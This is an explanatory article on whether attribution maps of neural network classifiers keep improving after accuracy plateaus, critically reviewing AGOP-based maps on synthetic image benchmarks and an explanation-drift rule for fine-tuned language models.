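# Whether explanation quality keeps improving after classification accuracy saturates during neural network training

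## Accuracy, attribution maps and what it means for an explanation to improve

An image classifier is a program that uses the pixels of a picture to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as dogs or lorries. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little over repeated passes, called epochs, through a set of labelled examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. Engineers decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep largely by accuracy, the share of examples the network classifies correctly in a validation or test set, which holds examples it did not train on.

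Accuracy usually plateaus, or saturates, before training ends, meaning that it no longer rises by more than its measurement error. The weights keep changing during the plateau, and so do the explanations computed from the network. For image classifiers, the explanation is often an attribution map, which scores each pixel by how much it mattered to a prediction. A doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. The checkpoint with the best accuracy may come too early for that doctor if the maps keep improving during the plateau, or too late if they get worse.

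### Logits, loss and accuracy

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and accuracy depends only on whether that class is correct. With two classes, a correct prediction at 51% probability counts the same as one at 99.9%.

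Accuracy changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Networks are usually trained on a finer measure, the cross-entropy loss, or negative log-likelihood. For one example it equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss is zero only when $p_y = 1$, which finite logits cannot produce, so the loss on an example can always be reduced further.

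Suppose a network gives the correct class a logit of 2 and the only other class a logit of 1. The correct class then has a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If further training triples both logits, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05, but the prediction stays the same. If the network instead gets the example wrong, with a logit of 1 for the correct class and 2 for the other, tripling the logits raises the loss from 1.31 to 3.05, again without changing the prediction. Late in training, a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, so larger logits lower the training loss. It still misclassifies some test examples, so the test loss can rise while accuracy stays the same.

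Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, but the share of validation images misclassified barely changed, from 9.1% to 8.9%. They advise using this error rate to decide when to stop training and ignoring a rising validation loss, which in their analysis mostly reflects growing weights. Their proofs cover linear classifiers and a few restricted cases of deeper networks; the CIFAR-10 run is an illustration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that test error on the harder CIFAR-100 collection fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose.

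The checkpoint with the best accuracy may not have the best calibration, though. Calibration, which Guo and colleagues were studying, is the agreement between the probabilities a network produces and how often its predictions are right. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) selected intermediate checkpoints by validation accuracy, by validation loss and by calibration error. For networks trained with cross-entropy, selecting by calibration error improved calibration on the test set but gave a significantly higher test error. So at least one useful property of a classifier peaks at a different time from accuracy, and the quality of its explanations might too.

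### Input gradients and attribution methods

The input gradient is the derivative of a logit with respect to each input value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated its use as a map by starting from a linear classifier. There the score of a class is $w^\top x + b$, and the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much the matching pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

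$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + \nabla f_c(x_0)^\top (x - x_0)$$

Here $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$. The absolute values of the gradient form the plain-gradient map, which later papers also call VanillaGrad or saliency. Bright pixels mark where a small change to the input would change the logit most.

Simonyan and colleagues used logits rather than probabilities because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Another reason to use logits late in training is that a probability close to 1 hardly changes with the input, so its gradient shrinks towards zero even where the logit still responds strongly.

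The plain gradient has a known blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, typically a black image, to the actual input:

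$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, Integrated Gradients gives the input an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline, a property called completeness. The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the image always gets zero. Several sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof of this fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

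*SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the plain gradients of many noisy copies of an image, which removes some of the speckle from the resulting map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients that flow into the final convolutional layer, the last layer that still keeps a rough grid of image positions, so its map is no finer than that grid. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It switches the inputs one at a time from baseline to actual value and averages each input's effect over the possible orders. With thousands of pixels, there are too many orders to compute, so in practice the values are estimates.

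These methods can disagree about the same function even when both work correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ rises from a baseline of 0 to 1 and $x_2$ rises from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase in output to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation attributes half to each input. They say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore have to use the same attribution method throughout.

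### The average gradient outer product

The maps above each describe one prediction. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, pools the input gradients of a whole dataset. With $n$ examples $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$, *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) defines it as

$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=1}^{n} \nabla f(x^{(s)})\, \nabla f(x^{(s)})^\top$$

Each term is a gradient multiplied by its own transpose, which gives a square matrix with one row and one column per input value. A classifier has several logits, so $f$ has to be defined as one of them. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026), which first used the matrix to make pixel maps for image classifiers, uses the logit of the class the network predicts for each image as $f$.

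Take a network with two inputs and a dataset of two examples, whose gradients are $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Then

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 9 & -3 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal, $\operatorname{diag}(M) = (9, 1)$, holds the average squared gradient for each input. Increasing the second input raises the logit in one example and lowers it in the other, so the plain average of the two gradients, $(3, 0)$, misses its influence. Squaring before averaging keeps the two effects from cancelling.

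The entries off the diagonal record whether two inputs act together. If both gradients had been $(3, 1)$, the diagonal would still be $(9, 1)$, but the other entries would be 3 instead of 0. A map built from $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ alone loses that difference, but it needs much less memory. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so the full matrix would have more than 22 billion entries. The map is also the same for every image, so it can only help where the class signal tends to appear in the same place.

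The full matrix describes the network's sensitivity along directions as well as to single pixels. For any direction $z$ of unit length, $z^\top M z$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes along $z$. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction to which the network is most sensitive on average, as *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains. In the example, that direction is the first input. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) adds that the matrix can be defined for any differentiable predictor and for the inner layers of a network. The matrix is of wider interest because of the Neural Feature Ansatz, a conjecture that relates it to the weights of trained networks.

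### Scores for attribution maps

Most scores compare an attribution map with a mask, a set of pixels that people have marked as carrying the class signal. In the synthetic benchmark that Katakam uses, each image is 8 by 8 pixels and the signal is a four-pixel shape, so the mask is exact.

- The pointing game counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the mask, and reports the share of images with a hit.
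- Intersection over union first applies a threshold, so that the map becomes a set of selected pixels. It then divides the number of pixels that the set and the mask share by the number that belong to at least one of them. The mean over all images is the mIoU.
- The share of attribution inside the mask is the sum of the scores on mask pixels divided by the sum of all scores. A map that spreads its scores evenly gets 4/64, or 6.25%.
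- The AUC against an annotation (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the annotated region outranks a randomly chosen pixel outside it, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5.

These are all localisation scores, but they can rate the same map very differently. Suppose a 64-pixel map has a four-pixel mask, and gives one mask pixel a score of 2 and every other pixel a score of 1. The map scores a hit in the pointing game. If the threshold keeps only the brightest pixel, the intersection over union is 1/4. The share inside the mask is 5/65, about 7.7% and barely above chance, and the AUC is 0.625. A report that maps "improved" between two checkpoints therefore means little unless it names the score.

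Deletion and insertion tests need no mask. In a deletion test, the experimenter erases pixels from the highest-scoring to the lowest and tracks the network's output for the class. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the output drops early, so a lower average is better. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher average is better. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) object that half-erased images are unlike the training data and that a change in calibration alone can shift the deletion score. They conclude that the test is unsuitable for comparing different models. The same problem applies to comparing two checkpoints of one training run, because calibration drifts during the plateau.

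### Change, better match and faithfulness

A map from a later checkpoint can differ from an earlier one without being better. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measures this kind of change as explanation drift, which is 1 minus the rank correlation between the attributions of consecutive epochs, averaged over a fixed set of inputs. A drift near zero means that the ranking has settled, but it may have settled on the wrong evidence.

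A later map may also match a human mask better, which localisation scores measure. This differs from faithfulness, which is how well the map reflects what the network uses. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores badly against a mask of the boat. A map that highlighted the hull would score well but mislead its reader. Sundararajan and colleagues make this point about evaluation with human-drawn boxes, using the example of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf beneath it. Synthetic images reduce the problem because the experimenter knows which pixels carry the signal. But a network might use only two of the four signal pixels, and then a map that marks all four matches the mask but overstates what the network uses.

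The attribution method can fail too. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes an experiment on images with artificial changes, such as watermarks, that a network has to exploit to reach high accuracy. As test accuracy rose during training, the networks came to rely more on the changed features, so the share of attribution on those features should have risen too. It rose most consistently for SHAP with a watermark, while the trend for the other maps and kinds of change was very mild or noisy. Conversely, a map may sharpen because the gradients have become less noisy, even though the network still relies on the same pixels.

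Published findings on late training differ. Katakam reports that $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ kept improving after accuracy had levelled off. Dhayalkar, working with language models that classify text, found that attributions settled early, while accuracy was still rising slowly. Other work reports that explanation maps get worse with longer training. Katakam's and Dhayalkar's findings could both hold for the same network if the small late changes all improved the map, since Katakam's claim is about the map's quality and Dhayalkar's is about how fast it changes.

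## The claim that attribution maps keep improving after accuracy stops rising

The claim that attribution maps keep improving after accuracy stops rising comes from *AGOP as Explanation*, which Raj Kiran Gupta Katakam of the finance company Credit Karma published in May 2026. It is one of six findings in the paper's conclusion, and most of the paper compares attribution methods on networks that have finished training. The paper appeared in the late-breaking track of an explainable-AI conference. In their *Preface* to the 2025 papers of the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence, Biecek, Nowaczyk and colleagues describe late-breaking results as research in progress.

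### Three maps from one matrix

Katakam builds three attribution maps from the AGOP:

- AGOP-Local is the plain-gradient map under another name.
- AGOP-Global is $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ itself, so it is the same for every image.
- AGOP-Weighted starts from the plain gradient and scales each pixel $j$ by how much that pixel matters on average:

$$a_j(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\right| \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{diag}(M)_j}{\max_k \operatorname{diag}(M)_k}}$$

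Katakam gathers $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ with a hook, a small piece of code that runs alongside training:

1. The network classifies a training image, and the hook takes the logit of the predicted class.
2. It computes the gradient of that logit with respect to every pixel.
3. It squares each entry of the gradient and adds the squares to a running sum that has one entry per pixel. An option called `only_correct` limits the sum to images that the network classifies correctly.
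4. It divides the sum by the number of images and saves the result to disk.
5. To explain a new prediction, AGOP-Global only has to read this file. AGOP-Weighted reads the file and computes one gradient.

The weighting is meant to suppress noise, since a pixel with a large gradient in one image but small gradients in the others loses most of its score. If $\operatorname{diag}(M) = (9, 1)$, the two inputs have weights of 1 and 1/3. An image with gradient $(3, -1)$ then gets scores of 3 and 1/3, which makes the more important input stand out more clearly. But an unusual image with gradient $(1, 3)$ gets scores of 1 and 1, so the weighted map doesn't show that the network responds three times as strongly to the second input.

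Katakam lists the loss of the off-diagonal entries as a limitation. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) illustrates this loss with the function $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. At the point $(1, -1)$, Integrated Gradients attributes +1 to each input. A reader might conclude that raising both inputs raises the output, but raising them by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Only the off-diagonal entries of the function's AGOP matrix, both −1, show that the two inputs affect the output in opposite directions.

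*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), a companion paper on tabular data, keeps these entries. It removes the directions of the AGOP matrix whose eigenvalues are below 1% of the largest, multiplies each gradient by the filtered matrix, and then multiplies the result by each input's distance from its average. In a test on a synthetic table where only five of 20 columns affect the class, multiplying the unfiltered gradient by the input put 46.1% of the attribution on the 15 irrelevant columns, while the filtered version put 24.4% there.

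The lower figure may be a less faithful explanation, even though it looks like a better one. The training labels in that test contained random errors, and the network fitted all of them while reaching only 85.1% accuracy on test data. A network may well have to use irrelevant columns to fit random errors. The benchmark scores a map against the formula that generated the data, so a filter that removes those columns improves the score whether or not the network used them. The same caution applies to any late improvement in $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ that Katakam measured against a mask.

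### Results on XAI-TRIS

The late-training claim comes from a benchmark of synthetic images. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, place T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, like those in the game Tetris, on noisy backgrounds. A network has to sort the images into two classes. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. The shape adds brightness to the noise.
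- The multiplicative task uses the same two positions, but the shape shrinks the noise beneath it towards zero.
- In the moving-shape task, the T or L appears at a random position and rotation.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, and each is either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match, so neither shape is informative alone.

Katakam used the 8-by-8-pixel version and a network with 234 weights. The small convolutional network that Clark and colleagues describe for these images is the same size, with four layers of four 2-by-2 filters and an output layer (20 + 3 × 68 + 10 weights). Katakam trained the network for 100 epochs with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and cosine annealing, which gradually lowers the learning rate. Clark and colleagues trained theirs for 500 epochs.

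On the linear task, AGOP-Weighted reached an mIoU of 0.314, against 0.218 for Integrated Gradients. On the multiplicative task, AGOP-Global reached 0.337, against 0.048. When the shape moved, Integrated Gradients did better, with 0.540 against 0.080 for AGOP. No method worked on XOR.

The multiplicative result is the most striking, because Integrated Gradients did worse than a random map. Katakam argues that single gradients are noisy in this task and that averaging over the training set cancels the noise. A simpler reason may be that Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, and in this task the shape pulls pixels towards zero. If the baseline is an image of zeros, as in the experiments by Clark and colleagues, the method gives low scores to the pixels that carry the signal. In that case, the gap has more to do with the choice of baseline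 than with the strength of $\operatorname{diag}(M)$.

The choice of mask also limits any fixed map to an average IoU of 0.5. Clark and colleagues count both shape positions as important in the linear and multiplicative tasks, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. Katakam's mask contains only the four pixels of the shape that is present. A fixed map that marks both positions selects eight pixels and shares four of them with each mask, for an IoU of 0.5. A map that marks only the T scores 1 on half of the images and 0 on the other half, which also averages 0.5. AGOP-Global's 0.337 is therefore about two thirds of the maximum.

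A fixed map cannot follow a moving shape, but the failure on XOR needs explaining. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be 1 for a bright shape and −1 for a dark one, and suppose that the network has learned the logit $s_1 s_2$ for the class in which the shapes match. The gradient is $(s_2, s_1)$, and both squared entries are 1 in every image, so $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ would mark both shapes clearly. The off-diagonal entries average to zero, so the interaction terms that Katakam proposes for future work would add nothing in this simple case. Since the methods that never use the AGOP also failed, the more likely causes are the mask or a network that had not learned the task. The convolutional network of Clark and colleagues reached 95.2% on XOR with white-noise backgrounds.

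Katakam's network was only about 50% accurate on the benchmark's other kind of background, in which neighbouring pixels have similar brightness. That is chance with two equally common classes, whereas Clark and colleagues reached between 86.4% and 99.5%, depending on the task. A network at chance has found no signal for a map to locate, so its localisation scores don't measure explanation quality.

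With these correlated backgrounds, a faithful map can score poorly against the mask. Suppose a shape pixel contains signal plus noise and a neighboring pixel contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly. The second pixel, which statisticians call a suppressor variable, is unrelated to the class but useful to the network. A faithful map must therefore mark it, which the benchmark counts as an error. A network that learned this subtraction late in training would classify better while its maps scored worse.

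Mask scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the network. Clark and colleagues included an edge-detection filter that uses only the image. It scored higher than nearly all the attribution methods on the moving-shape and XOR tasks when the backgrounds were correlated.

### Results on CLEVR-XAI

Katakam's other benchmark has more realistic pictures. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) rendered 10,000 scenes, each with three to ten simple objects at random locations, for *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Each picture comes with questions, such as what colour a certain object is, and the mask covers the objects that matter for the answer. Katakam further trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, on these pictures at 64 by 64 pixels.

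| Method | Pointing game | mIoU | Share inside mask | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.158 | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.07 |
| Plain gradient | 0.282 | 0.124 | 0.162 | 11.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.290 | 0.109 | 0.151 | 131.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.108 | 0.179 | 0.169 | 103.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.002 | 0.129 | 0.151 | 15.72 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.204 | 0.129 | 0.166 | 18.65 |
| AGOP-Global | 0.000 | 0.149 | 0.165 | 0.02 |

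Katakam reports that AGOP-Weighted beat Integrated Gradients by 18% on mIoU and that AGOP-Global beat it by 37%. Both figures are correct, but Integrated Gradients is a weak baseline here because it scored below a random map. AGOP-Weighted did no better than random. AGOP-Global did somewhat better than random but clearly worse than SmoothGrad, though it is thousands of times faster because it only reads a file.

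AGOP-Global does worse in the pointing game. The brightest pixel of a fixed map is the same in every picture, and in this test it never fell inside a mask. A random map scored a hit 15.8% of the time. The higher mIoU may come from the shape of the map, since Arras and colleagues point out that intersection over union favours maps that cover whole objects. A broad patch where objects often appear could score fairly well without following any of them. The deletion test does not distinguish between AGOP-Global, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and the random map, which all scored 0.479.

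Katakam concludes that all the core findings carry over from XAI-TRIS to CLEVR-XAI. That conclusion cannot cover the late-training claim, because Katakam computed $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ on CLEVR-XAI only once, from the best checkpoint (epoch 31 of 50). If the claim is right, a later checkpoint might have given a better map. Comparing the two maps would have been a useful second test, on a network with far more than 234 weights.

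### What the late-training claim says

Katakam reports that accuracy on XAI-TRIS saturated between epochs 70 and 85, while the quality of $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ kept improving until training ended at epoch 100. The abstract describes the improvement as monotonic, meaning that quality never fell from one measurement to the next.

The claim is about $\operatorname{diag}(M)$, one map for the whole dataset. It does not cover Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad or the plain gradient of a single image. AGOP-Weighted would probably improve too, because it uses $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ as its weights, but Katakam does not report that separately.

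The strongest version of the claim is that a network keeps learning where the signal is after its accuracy stops rising. This is plausible because a network can lose sensitivity to background pixels without changing any prediction. Clark and colleagues found that networks of different designs could all pass 80% accuracy on a task and still get very different explanation scores, so the same could be true of two checkpoints of one network.

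Logit growth late in training cannot by itself explain the improvement. Doubling every logit multiplies each entry of $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ by four, which leaves the ranking of the pixels and their shares of the total unchanged. For a freshly computed map to score better, the network has to become more sensitive to the pixels in the mask relative to those outside it. That would be a change in what the network has learned, and anyone choosing a checkpoint by accuracy would miss it.

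The paper offers little evidence for this claim. It gives no scores for individual epochs, so a reader cannot tell whether the late improvement was 0.1 or 0.001. It also does not state how many seeds (random starting points) Katakam used. The number matters because results vary between seeds. In the companion paper, Katakam repeated each synthetic experiment with four seeds, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and the true attributions on the linear task had a standard deviation of 0.061 around a mean of 0.559. Checkpoints of a single run should differ less than separate runs do, but one run cannot show that the trend is general.

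### How much training was left

Cosine annealing raises a further doubt, because the network may hardly have moved after its accuracy levelled off. The schedule sets the learning rate after a fraction $t$ of training to

$$\eta(t) = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos \pi t\right)$$

where $\eta_0$ is the starting rate. Assume that it runs once from $\eta_0$ to zero over the 100 epochs. Adding up the learning rate from $t$ to the end and dividing by the total for the whole run gives the share that is left:

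$$(1 - t) - \frac{\sin \pi t}{\pi}$$

This calculation is not in Katakam's paper and uses only the standard formula for the learning-rate schedule. After epoch 70, 4.2% of the run's summed learning rate remains, and after epoch 85, 0.55% remains. The whole run equals 50 epochs at the full starting rate, so the last 30 epochs equal about two such epochs and the last 15 about a quarter of one. Adam's steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the weights could change little in these late epochs.

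The learning rate schedule may also have caused the plateau. Accuracy could have stopped rising at around epoch 80 because the network had learned all it could, or because the steps had become too small to improve it further. The claim describes a network that has finished learning to classify only if the first explanation is right. A run at a constant learning rate would help distinguish them.

A small learning rate does not rule out a real improvement, though. While the rate is high, each batch of training images changes the weights substantially, which adds some noise to the gradients. As the rate falls, the weights settle and the gradients may become less noisy. Most of this would happen before epoch 85. The benefit would come from lowering the learning rate, so training for longer at a constant rate should not give the same result.

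### How an average can improve when the network does not

A more serious problem is how Katakam collects $\operatorname{diag}(M)$. The hook adds up squared gradients during training, and Katakam does not say whether the sum is ever reset. If it is not, the value at epoch 100 mixes gradients from all 100 epochs, including the earliest, when the network was barely trained. The average then keeps improving as long as good gradients from late epochs dilute the bad early ones.

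Suppose, for example, that the share of squared gradient on the four signal pixels starts at 6.25%, the value for an even spread, and rises steadily to 30% at epoch 70, when the network stops changing. If every epoch contributes equally to the sum, the running average at epoch 70 is only 18.1%, halfway between the two values. It then rises to 21.7% by epoch 100 because each additional epoch has a share of 30%, which is above the average.

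The average can rise even while the network gets worse. If the share falls from 30% at epoch 70 to 25% at epoch 100, it is still well above the running average throughout, and the average still climbs:

| Epoch | Frozen network: current share | Frozen network: running average | Worsening network: current share | Worsening network: running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30% | 18.1% | 30% | 18.1% |
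| 85 | 30% | 20.2% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 30% | 21.7% | 25% | 20.9% |

Larger logits would change these numbers, because late epochs with larger gradients would get more weight in the average. The average would then catch up sooner, but it would still keep rising after the network had frozen.

A running average would fit Katakam's reported results fairly well. It would explain why the improvement continued to the final epoch, when the learning rate was close to zero, and why it was monotonic, since averaging over many epochs smooths out the usual fluctuations between checkpoints. This does not prove that Katakam used a running average without resets. If the hook starts a new sum at every epoch, the objection largely disappears, but the doubts about seeds and the learning rate remain.

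Researchers could still support the claim by computing $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ from scratch at each checkpoint, holding the weights fixed and using the same images each time. This would take little work, because the network is tiny and the image-generation code is public in the repository *xai tris*. If the new maps still scored higher at epoch 100 than at epoch 85 across several seeds, the improvement would have to come from the network itself.

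## The view that explanations settle before accuracy does

If a network's explanations settle before its accuracy stops rising, they have little room to improve during the plateau, so engineers could keep choosing checkpoints by accuracy. Dhayalkar defends a version of this view for fine-tuning, which means training a language model a little further on one task after it has learned from a large body of text.

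In that setting, explanations could plausibly settle early. The model starts with a good deal of information about words, so it may soon learn which of them determine the answer. Further training would then mostly correct borderline cases and enlarge the logits, so the network's confidence could rise while its predictions still depended on much the same words.

### Explanation drift during fine-tuning

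Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on two classification tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In QNLI, it predicts whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Each run lasted five epochs, with three seeds for each combination of model and task.

The attributions here score tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. After each epoch, the measurement went as follows:

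1. Take 500 validation examples, the same ones every time. The network represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Multiply the embedding by the gradient of the output for the correct class, which gives the token's attribution.
2. Drop the signs and divide by the total, so that the attributions in each example add up to 1.
3. Compute the drift $D_t$, which is 1 minus the Spearman rank correlation with the previous epoch's attributions, averaged over the examples. It is 0 if the tokens keep their order and about 1 if the two orders are unrelated.

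Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. The "reasoning stabilization point" is the first epoch at which the average of two consecutive drifts is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, the median drift of the run:

$$\min\left\{t : \frac{D_t + D_{t+1}}{2} \le \tau\right\}, \qquad \tau = \operatorname{median}(D_2, D_3, D_4, D_5)$$

The threshold comes from the run itself, so nobody has to tune it on other data.

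The stabilisation point was epoch 3 in every run. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher than accuracy at that epoch, with gaps ranging from 0.23 percentage points for MiniLM on QNLI to 1.00 for DistilBERT on SST-2. Dhayalkar concludes that attributions stabilise by the time accuracy saturates.

The gap between accuracy at epoch 3 and peak accuracy is weak evidence that explanations settle before accuracy does. Peak accuracy is the highest value in the run, so random variation between epochs would usually put it slightly above the epoch 3 value even if accuracy had stopped rising by then.

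### Why the answer is always epoch 3

The rule gives epoch 3 for any drift curve that falls steadily over five epochs. The median of the four drift values is the average of the middle two, $D_3$ and $D_4$. The average of $D_2$ and $D_3$ is higher, so epoch 2 fails. The average of $D_3$ and $D_4$ equals the median, so epoch 3 passes.

Three invented curves show how little the result depends on what the network does:

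| Drift curve | $D_2$ | $D_3$ | $D_4$ | $D_5$ | Median | Average from epoch 2 | Average from epoch 3 | Stabilisation point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls quickly | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Hardly falls | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.385 | 0.395 | 0.385 | 3 |
| Falls and rebounds | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 3 |

In the second run, the ranking of tokens changes almost as much in the last epoch as in the first comparison, yet it still counts as stable from epoch 3 under the rule. In the third run, the drift nearly returns to its starting level. A run meets the rule if the first drift is the largest and the second is not the smallest.

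Dhayalkar also describes the rule in words, as drift that stays below the threshold for consecutive epochs. Applying that version to each epoch separately would give epoch 4 for every steadily falling curve. The two versions give answers one epoch apart, but the answer is fixed in advance either way.

Training for longer also changes the epoch the formula gives. If the drift falls steadily over 11 epochs, the formula gives epoch 6, and over 21 epochs it gives epoch 11. The first five epochs could be identical in all three runs. A rule that locates a real change in the network should not move it from epoch 3 to epoch 11 just because training continued. A fixed threshold, such as a drift of 0.05, would avoid this problem, but someone would have to justify the number.

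The drift curves do not depend on the rule, so the finding that drift dropped early and then stayed low still holds. The reason for the drop is less clear. Dhayalkar gives a learning rate of 0.00002 but does not say whether it stayed constant. Fine-tuning software often lowers the rate linearly to zero. In a five-epoch run, the second epoch would then contain 28% of the summed learning rate and the fifth only 4%. The falling rate alone would probably lower the drift, whether or not the network had settled on its final evidence.

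Five epochs is also hardly long enough to include a plateau. Katakam's claim of late improvement concerns the last 15 to 30 epochs of a 100-epoch run on a network trained from random weights. A fine-tuning run that ends two epochs after its supposed stabilisation point cannot show what would have happened over a period that long. Dhayalkar acknowledges that longer runs may have several periods of stability, which a single stabilisation point would miss.

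### What low drift can hide

The drift can be zero even when an explanation changes. Because the method drops the signs, a word could switch from counting for a class to counting against it without affecting the drift, as long as its rank stayed the same. A growing gap between the top word and the rest would not affect it either. Attribution can also concentrate on the right inputs while their order stays the same, an improvement that a localisation score such as the share inside a mask would detect but the drift would not.

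The rank correlation also weights all ranks equally. In a five-token sentence, swapping the two most important tokens gives a drift of 0.1, and so does swapping the two least important, though a reader would care much more about the first change. In long inputs, where most tokens matter little, much of the drift may come from reordering unimportant tokens.

Small drifts can also add up. A drift of 0.05 per epoch means a correlation of 0.95 between consecutive rankings, or an angle of about 18 degrees if each ranking is treated as a direction in space. In the worst case, every change is in the same direction, and after five epochs the angle is about 90 degrees and the correlation is close to zero. Random back-and-forth changes would accumulate much more slowly. Comparing each checkpoint with the final one would distinguish steady from random change, but the drift curve alone does not.

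Low drift is not necessarily a good sign. *COSE* (2023), which proposes a score for saliency maps, assumes that a map should change as the network learns, because the map is supposed to describe the network. An edge-detection filter, for example, has no drift because its output doesn't depend on the network. Multiplying gradients by embeddings is a far better method, but the embeddings probably change little at such a small learning rate, so one of the two factors in each attribution stays nearly fixed. This would make the ranking look somewhat steadier than the gradients are.

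### The planted shortcut

Dhayalkar's second experiment tests whether attributions reveal when a network is learning the wrong thing. Dhayalkar added a token to the start of each training example with 80% probability, using a different token for each class, so the token revealed the label. The validation examples had no added tokens. After each epoch, Dhayalkar measured the share of attribution that went to the added token in 200 training examples that contained it.

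This share peaked near epoch 3, while validation accuracy stayed competitive. The accuracy curve looked like that of a normal fine-tuning run, but the attributions showed that the network was relying on a token that would not exist in real use.

Accuracy did suffer, though, as a comparison with the ordinary runs makes clear:

| Network and task | Peak accuracy, ordinary training | Peak accuracy, planted shortcut | Difference in points |
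|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 91.21% | 89.87% | −1.34 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.91% | 84.56% | −4.35 |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 92.09% | 90.63% | −1.46 |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.39% | 88.82% | −2.57 |

A loss of 4.35 points is considerable, but an engineer who doesn't know that the training data contains a shortcut has no clean run for comparison and would see nothing alarming in 84.56% alone.

The experiment supports inspecting attributions more than it supports measuring drift. The stabilisation point was epoch 3 with and without the shortcut, so it did not reveal the shortcut. The share of attribution on the extra token did, but Dhayalkar could compute that share only because the shortcut's location was known. With a real dataset, someone would have to read the attributions and notice that an odd token repeatedly ranks highest.

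It also undermines the advice to choose a checkpoint from the stable period. If the share on the shortcut peaks near the stabilisation point, that checkpoint may rely on the shortcut most. Dhayalkar suggests that stopping there could preserve or improve accuracy on unfamiliar data, but reports no test of this, and the paper still contains an editing note that the suggestion could perhaps be cut.

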